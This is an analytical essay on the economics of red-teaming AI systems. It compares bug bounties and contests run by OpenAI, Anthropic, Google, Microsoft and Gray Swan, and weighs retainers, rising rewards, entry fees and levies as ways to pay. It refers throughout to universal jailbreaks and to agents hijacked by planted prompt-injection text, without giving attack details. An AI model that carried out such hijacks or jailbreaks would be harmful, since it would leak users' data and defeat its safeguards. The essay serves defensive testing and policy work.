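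Drift can occur even if nobody changes the model. An agent that saves notes for later use may act on old notes, and another company may change a website or tool that the agent relies on. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* bases its recommendation on systems theory, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. It does not report an experiment in which monitoring caught a flaw earlier than testing would have, or specify how large a change should cause concern.

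An operator could follow this recommendation by sending the live system the same 500 forbidden requests every week. Suppose the system normally refuses 98% of them, or 490. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about six, so a fall to 475 would be a good reason to start a full test at once instead of waiting for the scheduled date. The weekly check costs little because a computer can send the requests and count most of the refusals.

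But a company that tracks 40 such measures every week, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per check, will get about 21 false alarms a year. If each one led to a $50,000 test, they would cost the company about $1 million a year. Staff may also start to ignore the alarms, a problem that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls alert fatigue. Repeating a suspicious check the next day, before booking testers, would remove most of the false alarms at almost no cost.

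Steady results don't show that the system is safe, because the 500 requests contain no new attacks. In the email example, the agent would have behaved the same way in May as in April, so monitoring would have shown no change until someone used the new tool against the agent. Monitoring can give a company reason to test earlier than planned, but it can't justify postponing a test that is due.

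## What do AI companies pay for, and what have they paid?

AI companies also pay outsiders to attack their systems. Most of their programmes pay for flaws that staff can reproduce and repair, such as an agent leaking a user's email, but not for ordinary jailbreaks. The exceptions are a few private programmes that pay tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak, mainly in biology.

### What the programmes offer

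OpenAI has three programmes. One of them, the Safety Bug Bounty, opened to the public in March 2026. It covers problems that could cause harm but don't count as software vulnerabilities. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) lists three groups of eligible problems. The first is agents that do something harmful, for instance after being hijacked by text that an attacker planted. The leak that Radware found in ChatGPT's research agent was a flaw of this kind. The second is leaks of OpenAI's secrets, including information about how its models reason. The third is ways around account controls, such as evading a ban. Fixing problems in the last two groups mostly protects OpenAI, not its users.

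The maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a bug hunter must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend a way to reduce it. OpenAI still decides whether to pay and how much.

OpenAI's public programme excludes general jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI's explanation for excluding forbidden content, that such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". The exclusion makes some financial sense, because if nobody can repair the underlying flaw, a company that paid for every jailbreak could end up paying for rewordings of the same one indefinitely. But it also means the programme offers no reward for many of the flaws that attackers use.

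OpenAI pays for one kind of jailbreak in a separate private programme. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry without triggering moderation. The first team to do this with several prompts would get $10,000. A later round for GPT-5.5 kept the $25,000 reward but used five questions. In July 2026, the *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the programme ongoing, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

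The third programme covers ordinary software vulnerabilities. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. The limit for exceptional finds is still $100,000, but bonuses for good reports and loyal bug hunters can bring the total to $172,000.

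OpenAI's classification of a report can greatly affect how much the person who wrote it is paid. Its staff may move reports between the safety and security programmes, and the top base reward in the security programme is 13 times the maximum in the safety programme.

Anthropic has concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in August 2024. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for breaking an unreleased version of its filters. That round closed on 18 May 2025, and participants then moved to a new programme. The forum post gives the current maximum as $35,000, for jailbreaks that get answers to a fixed set of harmful biology questions. The bypass that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 was narrow and concerned hacking, so it would not have qualified.

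Anthropic also pays a bounty for software vulnerabilities, but it can be hard to decide what counts as a vulnerability. For example, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic's security bounty policy excludes this, treating it as the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on.

Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for rogue actions in flagship products such as Search and Gmail, or up to $30,000 with bonuses (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are excluded, but McDade's forum post lists rogue actions caused by prompt injection as eligible. Google seems to pay for a prompt injection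 only when it causes damage. Getting Gemini to repeat a planted sentence would presumably earn nothing, but getting it to send someone's private email to a stranger could earn a large reward.

Microsoft pays for reports of weaknesses in its Copilot assistants if it rates them moderate or worse and they still work on the latest version. This condition is riskier for people looking for AI flaws than for those looking for software bugs, because a routine model update could stop an attack from working before Microsoft tests it. eWeek reports that Microsoft pays at most $5,000 for moderate flaws, such as one that reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and as little as $250 if the report is poor. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a separate month-long bounty for participants in a hacking event, with rewards of up to $30,000.

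| Programme | Main targets | Maximum reward | Who may enter | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public | Ongoing |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Approved applicants | Ongoing |
| OpenAI security | Software vulnerabilities | $100,000; $172,000 with bonuses | Public | Ongoing |
| Anthropic jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 | Approved applicants and invited researchers | Apparently ongoing |
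| Google AI | Rogue actions, data leaks, model theft | $20,000; $30,000 with bonuses | Public | Ongoing |
| Microsoft Copilot | Weaknesses of moderate severity or worse | $5,000 for moderate severity | Public | Ongoing |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot event | Weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30,000 | Event participants | February to March 2026 |

Some large developers offered much less, at least in 2025. The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Meta's programme covered only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model. OpenAI had no paid jailbreak programme at the time of the comparison but has since started one, so the other entries may have changed too.

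The rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen from $15,000 to $35,000 at Anthropic and from $25,000 to $50,000 at OpenAI. Anthropic's test results suggest that universal jailbreaks are becoming scarce, but the higher rewards add little evidence for this. The companies may be offering more because jailbreaks can do more damage now that models are more capable, or because they are competing for the same few experts. A large offer is also cheap if the company doesn't expect anyone to collect it. If there is a 2% chance that somebody wins, raising the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 adds only $500 to the expected cost.

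### What the companies have paid

Published payment figures are incomplete, and few of them separate AI flaws from ordinary software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's security programme has the longest record. Fortune (2023) reported 14 finds in its first day or so, with an average reward of $1,287.50. OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, when it raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*). A year later the total was 409 (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*).

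OpenAI rewarded about as many reports in the year after it raised the maximum reward as in the two years before. The higher maximum may have helped, but OpenAI also had more products for hunters to attack, and hunters had better AI tools. Few hunters can have earned anything near the maximum. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives an average reward of $590.95 for the three months to spring 2026, less than half the average in the programme's first days. At that average, the 417 rewards to date would total about $250,000, but the true total could be quite different because the average covers only three months.

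Google had paid bug hunters more than $430,000 for AI-related finds by October 2025, about two years after it began accepting them. SecurityWeek puts Google's rewards for all products at $17 million in 2025 alone, so AI finds accounted for perhaps 1% to 2% of a typical year's payments.

Microsoft publishes a larger total, but it covers every Microsoft product and so is even less informative about AI. The company paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in one year, up from $17 million to 344 researchers the year before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Part of the increase in the total came from a new policy that made many more products and kinds of research eligible.

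The clearest figure for Anthropic is the $55,000 it paid the four winners of its 2025 filter demonstration. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one winner used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak and two used several separate jailbreaks. The payments came to roughly $15 per hour of attack, far less than a professional tester would charge, and nearly all the participants earned nothing.

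OpenAI did not say in either announcement about its biology programme whether anyone has won. Its $50,000 offer shows what it would pay for a universal jailbreak, but judging how hard one is to find would require knowing whether anyone has won and how many hours participants spent.

Bounties are only part of what companies spend on outside testers. OpenAI has hired the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its networks. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that researchers from another firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. The announcement does not give a price.

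### Six rewards in OpenAI's safety programme

Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's safety programme, displays a running count of rewards. A few days after the public launch, Quinn reported two rewards averaging $500. By June 2026 the forum post listed six, with an average of $250 over the previous three months. Since $250 is the minimum reward, every reward in those three months must have been $250. If all four later rewards were $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 altogether, less than a third of the maximum reward for a single report.

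According to the post, the programme began in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it publicly. OpenAI may have run it privately at first. If so, it gave six rewards in almost a year, which is an even lower rate.

The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. This is possible, because OpenAI attacks and retrains its own agents. Contestants broke every model in the prompt injection contest, but those models had no extra filters, and contestants didn't have to show that an attack was reliable enough for a bounty.

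Another explanation is that few people were trying. Anyone can take part, but most users have probably never heard of the programme, and a skilled bug hunter could earn more elsewhere. Google's maximum payment for a similar agent flaw is nearly three times as high. The programme's newness is a weaker explanation, because most bug bounties receive a burst of reports in their first few weeks.

The post also raises the possibility that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. It gives no evidence for this, but outsiders can't rule it out because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why. A more innocent possibility is that OpenAI moved some valid reports to the security programme, where they would be counted instead.

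As with other bounties, the count means little without knowing how many people searched. OpenAI presumably knows how many reports it received, which would give a rough idea.

### Must an attack work half the time?

To qualify for OpenAI's safety programme, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least 50% of the time. The forum post calls this "far too high of a burden". Such a rule would exclude few software vulnerabilities, but AI models respond less predictably than ordinary software, so a real flaw may appear in only a small share of attempts.

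Suppose one planted email hijacks an agent 60% of the time but reaches only 100 users, while another hijacks it 5% of the time and reaches 10,000. The first causes 60 failures and the second causes 500, but only the first meets OpenAI's threshold. Sending more emails costs an attacker almost nothing, so a low success rate does little to protect users.

The main argument for the rule is that unreliable attacks take longer to check. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. For an attack that works 5% of the time, the reviewer needs 59 tries for a 95% chance. If resetting the test mailbox, running the agent and inspecting the result takes six minutes per try, the reviewer needs half an hour for the first attack and almost six hours for the second.

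Worthless reports make the problem worse, because a few failed attempts aren't enough to rule out an attack that is said to work 5% of the time. If OpenAI received 100 such reports and only five were real, its staff would spend about 560 hours on the other 95. Many programmes already struggle to keep up. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

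This argument is weaker if a computer can do the checking. A company with an automated attacker like Shade could replay a reported attack 59 times with little staff time. It would still need people to set up unusual cases and judge whether the result was harmful, but most reports about a common product, such as an email agent, could probably use the same test setup.

The threshold is also hard to apply fairly with only a few tries. If a reviewer tries an attack ten times and its true success rate is 50%, there is about a 38% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and the reviewer will wrongly reject it. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of passing the same check. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many tries its reviewers make.

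OpenAI may be more flexible than the announcement suggests. The programme's detailed rules, as the post quotes them, "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", but require the hunter to show that the success was not a fluke. A severe attack with a 5% success rate could therefore earn a reward, but hunters who read only the announcement may assume it can't and not report it.

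The post argues for a much lower threshold, or even a single success. Its main example is a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. That is a good reason to take rare jailbreaks seriously, but the 50% rule covers hijacked agents, and OpenAI handles biological jailbreaks in its other programme. For agents, the stronger argument for a lower threshold is that an attacker can reach many people. But a single success is weak evidence of how often an attack works, because a hunter may try 1,000 times and report only the one success. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries would still succeed about ten times in 10,000 exposures. That could matter if each success emptied a bank account, but would hardly matter if each one deleted a calendar entry.

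### Prize money per successful attack

Successful attacks appear to cost far less through contests than through bounties. Prize money averaged about $2.80 per successful attack in Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge (about $170,000 for more than 62,000 successes) and about $4.60 in its later prompt injection contest (about $40,000 for 8,648).

The difference between the two figures doesn't mean that the later models were harder to break. The cost of a success is the prize money per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed:

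agent challenge: $0.095 / 3.4% ≈ $2.80

prompt injection contest: $0.147 / 3.2% ≈ $4.60.

The success rates are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from prize money per attempt. Contestants in the agent challenge averaged about 900 attempts each, compared with about 585 in the prompt injection contest, while the prize money per contestant was just under $90 in both.

Neither figure is the price of a distinct flaw, because reworded attacks counted as new successes. In the prompt injection contest, one template produced 63 successes. At $4.60 each, that comes to about $290 of prize money for what may have been a single flaw. If each of the 27 strategies in that contest counted as one flaw instead, the price would be about $1,500 per flaw, more than 300 times the price per success.

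Google's bounties averaged about $4,200 per vulnerability in late 2024, and its staff confirmed that each one was valid and new before paying. A contest sponsor, by contrast, gets thousands of overlapping attacks on simulated tasks and still has to work out which flaws they share and whether they affect the real product. Prize money also excludes the organisers' spending on staff, computing and judging.

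A fixed prize pool makes the price per success even less informative, since more successes lower it. Gray Swan's new contest for AI agents has $300,000 in prizes, more than the two earlier pools combined (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That comes to $3 per success if contestants succeed 100,000 times and $30 if they succeed 10,000 times, even if they find the same flaws in both cases.

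## How should continuing testing be funded and rewarded?

Bounties and contests pay only for successful attacks. This works while a system has plenty of easy flaws. As those disappear, each flaw takes longer to find, and testers go unpaid for the hours that turn up nothing. On HackerOne, bug hunters respond by moving to newer programmes. If people who test AI systems do the same, the best-defended systems will lose testers when the remaining flaws take the most skill to find.

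Gray Swan may already be seeing this. In October 2026 its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were able and willing to attack frontier models. When the company opened its contest platform in 2024, most of the targets were chatbots, and skilled contestants could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. The targets are now agents, and an attacker may have to plant text on a website or post images to a forum, which takes more technical skill.

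This is one executive's impression, and the platform's online community still has about 15,000 members. Fredrikson said the community would have shrunk if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people interested. The new skills alone could explain the smaller pool of testers, even if agents still have many flaws.

On 20 October Gray Swan relaunched the platform with a $300,000 contest in indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and new scenarios were due every week until 2 November. By Gray Swan's count, the first contest had 631 participants and $40,000 in prizes, or about $63 per participant. If the new one attracts 2,000 people, slightly more than the 2025 agent challenge did, the average will be $150, which is still a few hours' pay for a professional.

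The relaunched platform also has beginners' challenges, training certificates and a way for top performers to join real testing projects. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Training may do more than prizes to increase the number of testers, particularly if it leads to regular paid work.

### A tester's hourly income

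Suppose a tester could earn $75 an hour in other security work. An AI company offers a bounty of $5,000 per flaw, and there is an 80% chance that a flaw the tester finds is new and the company accepts it. The tester's expected income per hour is

reward × chance of acceptance / hours per find.

The company could instead offer a retainer, a fixed payment for an agreed amount of time. In this example, the retainer is $6,000 a month for 80 hours, or $75 an hour. All these figures are invented.

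| | Easy flaws remain | Only hard flaws remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per find | 40 | 200 |
| Expected hourly income, bounty | $100 | $20 |
| Chance of earning nothing in a month, bounty | 20% | 73% |
| Hourly income, retainer | $75 | $75 |
| Bounty needed to match the retainer | $3,750 | $18,750 |

The bounty pays better than the retainer at first, but once only hard flaws remain, a tester with other options will leave. Raising the bounty to $18,750 would bring the tester's average pay back to $75 an hour. The company would then pay the same on average under either arrangement, but a tester on the bounty would still earn nothing in almost three months out of four. Many people would want more than $18,750 to accept that risk.

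A company can bear the risk more easily. If it put 20 such testers on retainers and they searched different parts of the system, together they would find about six new flaws a month and would almost never go a month without finding one. Retainers are therefore likely to be cheaper than bounties for flaws that take a long time to find.

The drawback of a retainer is that it pays for time whether or not the tester uses it well. The company can't judge this from one month without a find, because even a diligent tester has a 73% chance of finding nothing in a month. A year without a find is more suspicious, since a diligent tester has only about a 2% chance of finding nothing for that long. To learn sooner, the company could secretly restore an old flaw in a copy of the system, give that copy to testers, and see who finds the flaw.

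A funder could also combine hourly pay with a bonus for each accepted flaw. At $40 an hour plus $8,750 per flaw, a tester who takes 200 hours to find each one earns an average of $83.75 an hour. Someone working 80 hours a month can count on $3,200 and still has a good reason to keep looking for flaws.

### What each design rewards

| Design | What it rewards | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
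| Flat bounty | New flaws, at a fixed price | Testers leave when finds become rare |
| Rising reward | New flaws, with more money after a long gap | Testers delay their reports |
| Timed campaign | Work on a new feature | Testers save up flaws for the next campaign |
| Loyalty bonus | Repeated good reports | The same people run out of ideas |
| Retainer | Availability and skill | The company pays for idle time |
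| Paid hours without a find | Searches with a record of what the tester tried | Testers pad the record with easy work |
| Salaried team | Detailed knowledge of the system | Staff share the developers' assumptions |

#### Rewards that rise until someone reports

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, develops a proposal by Stuart Schechter in which the reward for a software vulnerability grows until someone claims it:

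R = R₀ + εt,

where R₀ is the starting reward, ε is the daily increase and t is the number of days since the last accepted report. Each accepted report returns the reward to R₀. This is an auction in which the price rises until a tester is willing to sell. The company doesn't have to guess what a rare find is worth, because the reward keeps growing until somebody thinks the search is worthwhile.

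The company can also limit its spending in advance. If testers report v vulnerabilities in T days, it pays at most

εT + vR₀,

because it pays out each day's increase no more than once. With R₀ = $1,000, ε = $100 and 20 reports in a year, the most it can pay is $56,500, however the reports are spaced.

Ozment acknowledges that keeping the cost low slows testing. The tester who needs $18,750 to take on a 200-hour search would wait about 178 days for the reward to reach that level. If the reward rose by $1,000 a day instead, the wait would be about 18 days, but the company could pay up to $385,000 in a year.

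A tester who has found a vulnerability may delay reporting it, because each day of waiting adds $100 to the reward. But the tester loses the whole reward if someone else reports the same vulnerability first. If the risk of that is 2% a day, the tester gains on average by waiting until the reward reaches about $5,000. That takes 40 days, during which users remain exposed. More competition shortens the delay. Testers could also agree to delay their reports together, so Ozment would keep the exact number of testers secret.

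Both sides can cheat in other ways. A tester could report a vulnerability and then sell it to criminals before the company repairs it. Ozment would reduce the reward if attacks appeared before the repair. A company could plant a vulnerability and have an accomplice report it to bring a high reward back down. To make cheating harder, an independent third party would judge the reports and hold the prize money.

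With AI systems, testers can also reword a successful attack and submit it again. If a flat $5,000 bounty had counted every rewording as new, the 63 successes from one template in the prompt injection contest would have cost $315,000. With a rising reward, a company would pay the full amount for the first success and little more than R₀ for each one that followed soon after. But every accepted rewording would reset the reward, which would discourage people looking for something new. The company should therefore reset the reward only for a new technique.

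#### Campaigns and loyalty bonuses

Testers have to learn a product before they can break it, and they need to find several flaws to make that time worthwhile. Ozment therefore recommends unusually high rewards at the start. A company can also compensate testers for learning a new feature by raising rewards for a limited time. If an agent gains access to users' calendars, for example, the company could double its rewards for calendar attacks for a month.

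A campaign that offers higher rewards for flaws in a new feature must be long enough for testers to learn the feature. In Anthropic's week-long filter demonstration, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions until the last two days. Regular campaigns also give testers a reason to withhold flaws they find between campaigns. The company can avoid this by paying the higher rewards only for flaws that did not exist before the new feature.

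Loyalty bonuses encourage people to keep testing after the easy vulnerabilities have been found. GitHub (2026) now runs a permanent programme for invited hunters, who earn three to four times the public rates. They receive at least $30,000 for a critical vulnerability, compared with $10,000 for everyone else, and $7,500 for a medium one, compared with $2,000. Hunters can qualify with one critical find, two high, four medium or seven low. A hunter who qualifies with seven low finds earns $1,750 for them at public rates, then $1,000 instead of $250 for the next low find.

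A loyalty scheme may lead a company to spend most of its money on people whose methods it already knows. So the scheme should leave enough to attract newcomers like the few very productive ones Wang and colleagues found at Google.

#### Paying for searches that find nothing

A company could also pay testers for hours in which they find nothing, provided they record what they tried. These records would show the hours worked and the failed attempts, which bounty data usually lack.

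Testers may fill their hours with attacks they expect to fail. A reviewer could discourage this by reading a random sample of the records and paying only for serious attempts. The sample can be small. If 30 of a tester's 100 attempts are padding, a reviewer who checks 10 at random has about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 30.

Companies can also pay for methods of finding flaws. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the market for undisclosed software vulnerabilities. In the model, rewarding tools and techniques for finding vulnerabilities depleted attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than paying bounties for individual vulnerabilities, though those bounties still helped, especially in less mature software. These results come from a model, and HackerOne sells bounty services, but the idea suits AI because one technique can produce many successful attacks.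 A company could pay once for a new technique and use an automated attacker to generate variations.

Salaried testers can work on versions that outsiders haven't seen, and they don't lose income when they rarely find flaws. But they may share the developers' blind spots and depend on the same managers as the developers for promotion. For a well-defended system, the best arrangement is probably a salaried team and outside testers on retainers, with a public bounty for people who find a flaw by chance.

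### The cost of checking reports

A company pays its staff to read bad reports as well as good ones, so

cost per valid find = reward + cost of checking one report / share of reports that are valid.

If each valid find earns a $2,000 reward and each report costs $200 to check, a valid find costs $2,400 in total when half of the reports are valid, $6,000 when 5% are, and $22,000 when only 1% are. AI makes it easy to write convincing reports, which can lower the share that are valid. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's safety bounty, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March. Most were false alarms or low-quality AI-written reports.

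Several major software programmes closed, paused or changed their rules in 2026 because they received too many reports.

#### Curl

Curl, the data transfer library, ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blames the heavy load of junk reports in 2025 and early 2026. Curl resumed taking reports through HackerOne in March, but without rewards. Stenberg then found that junk was no longer a problem, although nearly every report involved AI. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the share of reports describing a real vulnerability returned to about 15% or 16%.

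Ending the rewards may have driven away people who sent junk for money. But AI tools were improving quickly at the time, and Mozilla noticed a similar change in quality, so ending the rewards may not have been the main cause.

The better reports were also a burden. In *The pressure* (2026), written in May, Stenberg says that curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The team has to check each report and judge how serious the problem is. If the vulnerability is real, someone must write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an explanation. If checking takes three hours per report and 15% of reports are valid, the team spends 20 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability, before anyone starts on the fix.

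Stenberg was spending almost every working day on these reports and was also worried about his colleagues' health. Curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so that its maintainers could rest, though customers with paid support contracts still got help.

#### Google

In March, Google tried to filter out bad reports to its bug bounty for open-source software. For some tiers, it began to require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, or a fix that the project had already accepted (CSO Online, 2026). On 1 October, it stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026).

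Google suspended its open-source bug bounty, which had offered rewards from $100 to $31,337, because of AI vulnerability reports (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The programme still accepts reports about its software supply chain, and Google promised an update on the rest in early 2027. In the meantime, Google suggests its other bounties or its Patch Rewards Program, which pays people for improving the security of its open-source projects.

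#### GitHub and the Internet Bug Bounty

From 27 July, GitHub cut its public rewards as part of the change that created its programme for invited hunters. It said its queue was growing and it wanted fewer low-effort and AI-written reports. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) calculates that public rewards fell by at least half at every level of severity. The reward for a critical vulnerability had previously been $20,000 to more than $30,000.

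HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty is a shared fund for open-source software. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that it had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found vulnerabilities and 20% towards repairs. When HackerOne stopped accepting submissions, it said that AI was speeding up discovery and that the number of vulnerabilities being found was out of balance with the capacity to repair them.

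Better filters would help Google more than they would help the Internet Bug Bounty. If a project receives valid reports of more flaws than it can repair, it will have a backlog even with a perfect filter, and the money would do more good if spent on repairs. AI companies could face both problems, with many invalid reports to filter out and more valid ones than they can act on.

### Keeping out worthless reports

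Curl tried several remedies before it ended its bounty. According to LWN, it asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

#### Entry fees

Schechter's proposal, as Ozment describes it, charges testers the cost of processing a report. Suppose the reward is $5,000 and the company charges $250, which it refunds if the report is valid. Submitting a report makes financial sense only if it has more than about a 5% chance of being valid. A careful tester whose reports are valid 80% of the time would lose an average of $50 per report to the fee, which is small compared with the expected reward of $4,000.

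The fee would deter many people who can't afford $250, as well as users who find a flaw by chance and have no interest in bounties. People who wrongly believe their reports are excellent would keep submitting them, at least until they had lost a few payments. The company would also earn money by rejecting reports, so someone else should keep the fees. For a company that wants to hear about every serious flaw, these drawbacks probably outweigh the savings. It could instead charge only people who have already sent several bad reports.

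#### Reputation limits

GitHub now limits bug hunters to four submissions until they reach a required HackerOne score, which reflects the quality of their past reports. If half of a newcomer's reports are valid, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four will be. If only 16% are valid, as at curl, the chance is about 50%.

Limiting each account to four submissions seems fairer than charging a fee because it costs an honest newcomer nothing. But someone who can open ten accounts gets 40 submissions, so the limit works only if the platform can tell when one person has several accounts. A company should also exempt urgent reports, because someone who has used all four submissions may still find a dangerous flaw.

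#### Automated checking

Software companies, including Mozilla and GitHub, increasingly expect bug reports to include a working demonstration. When the flaw is in an AI system, the company can replay the reported attack automatically. An attack that works 5% of the time needs 59 tries to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At 50 cents a try, that would cost about $30.

Automatic checks won't reduce a flood of reports about real but minor flaws, because a minor flaw can pass the checks as easily as a serious one. Google's stricter proof rules did not prevent its October pause, though they applied to only part of the programme.

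SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google has also lowered rewards for Chrome and moved its Android programme towards kinds of vulnerability that AI tools find harder to detect. It now pays up to $1.5 million for one especially difficult attack on a Pixel phone. An AI company could similarly run its own automated attacker first and pay outsiders only for flaws that attacker missed. To be fair to testers, the company would have to record the automated finds before outside reports arrived, perhaps with a third party, so that it couldn't falsely claim that it had already found a reported flaw.

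### Who should pay?

#### Developers

Developers are the obvious source of money for most testing because they profit from the product, can repair it, and can decide when to test it. Any cost they avoid by testing less falls on somebody else. But a developer that would pay for only a small share of the damage has too little reason to test. It also chooses which testers to rehire, so they may hesitate to embarrass a good customer.

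Open-source projects often have no company to fund them. Stenberg estimates that curl has thirty billion installations, and he wants more of the companies that use it to buy support contracts. Some already do, which lets a few people work on curl full-time, but most users benefit from the repairs without paying. The same could happen with AI models that anyone can download if their developers stop paying for tests while others keep using the models.

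#### Joint sponsors

Companies can share the cost of finding attacks that work on several of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all supported the 2025 agent challenge, so contestants could look for weaknesses that the models had in common. But each company could let the others pay, especially if the organisers publish the results. To encourage sponsorship, organisers could give sponsors the full data a few months early, though this would leave users of other companies' models exposed for longer.

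Many projects can also lose their reward money at once when they rely on a shared fund. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer project had relied on the Internet Bug Bounty for its rewards since 2016 and had no budget of its own to pay them when the fund paused. Node.js still accepts and checks reports but can't pay for them. A shared fund would be safer if sponsors committed money for several years and had to give a year's notice before leaving.

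Companies have also begun to fund triage jointly. According to daily.dev, Google, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers handle the surge in AI-written reports. This is about eight times what the Internet Bug Bounty had paid out since 2012.

#### Governments

Governments have the strongest reason to pay when a flaw could harm many people who never used the product. They can also provide expertise and a judge that doesn't sell AI models. For the 2025 agent challenge, Gray Swan announced that the US AI Safety Institute would join its British counterpart in judging the entries. CAISI, the US centre, also helped analyse the later prompt injection contest.

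Ministers can cut public funding, and an agency may keep its findings secret for security reasons. If taxpayers fund tests that developers would otherwise have bought, they are also subsidising profitable companies. A government should therefore spend mainly on testing for the most dangerous kinds of misuse and on checking the companies' own results.

#### Insurers

An insurer that would have to pay for the damage from a flaw has a reason to reward good testing. It could offer a lower premium to a company that retests its agent every month, or refuse to cover one that doesn't. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking leading models could help insurers set prices, because they varied by more than a hundredfold. Insurers could also make cover conditional on meeting the minimum standard for safeguards that FAR.AI published along with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

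Insurance might give developers an extra reason to test for failures that cause frequent, moderate losses, such as agents leaking customers' data, because insurers can learn from past claims which precautions help. They have no such claims to learn from for a biological attack, and the damage could exceed anything they could pay. They would probably exclude it from the policy, which would leave the developer with no extra reason to test for it.

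#### A levy

A levy would require every developer above a certain size to pay into a fund that hires testers. These developers could not leave the cost to competitors or choose who tested them. Even a tiny charge could raise a useful amount. If AI services handled 2 billion queries a day and paid one cent per thousand queries, the levy would raise about $7.3 million a year, enough to pay nearly 50 full-time testers at $75 an hour, before overheads.

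A charge per query would miss models that people run on their own computers, and it would apply the same rate to safe and dangerous products. A levy based on revenue and risk would be fairer but harder to administer. The fund would also need the legal power to test products whose developers objected.

Developers should pay for routine testing and triage, and a levy should fund independent tests for flaws that could do enormous harm. Until a government introduces a levy, joint sponsorship with a long-term commitment is a reasonable substitute. Insurance can add pressure to keep testing where losses are common enough for insurers to price the risk.

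### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outside testers could learn more if companies let them work in-house, where they could see unreleased models and records of earlier attacks. Some already get more access than the public. According to Kahn, Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, but the vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. The public may never learn what they find.

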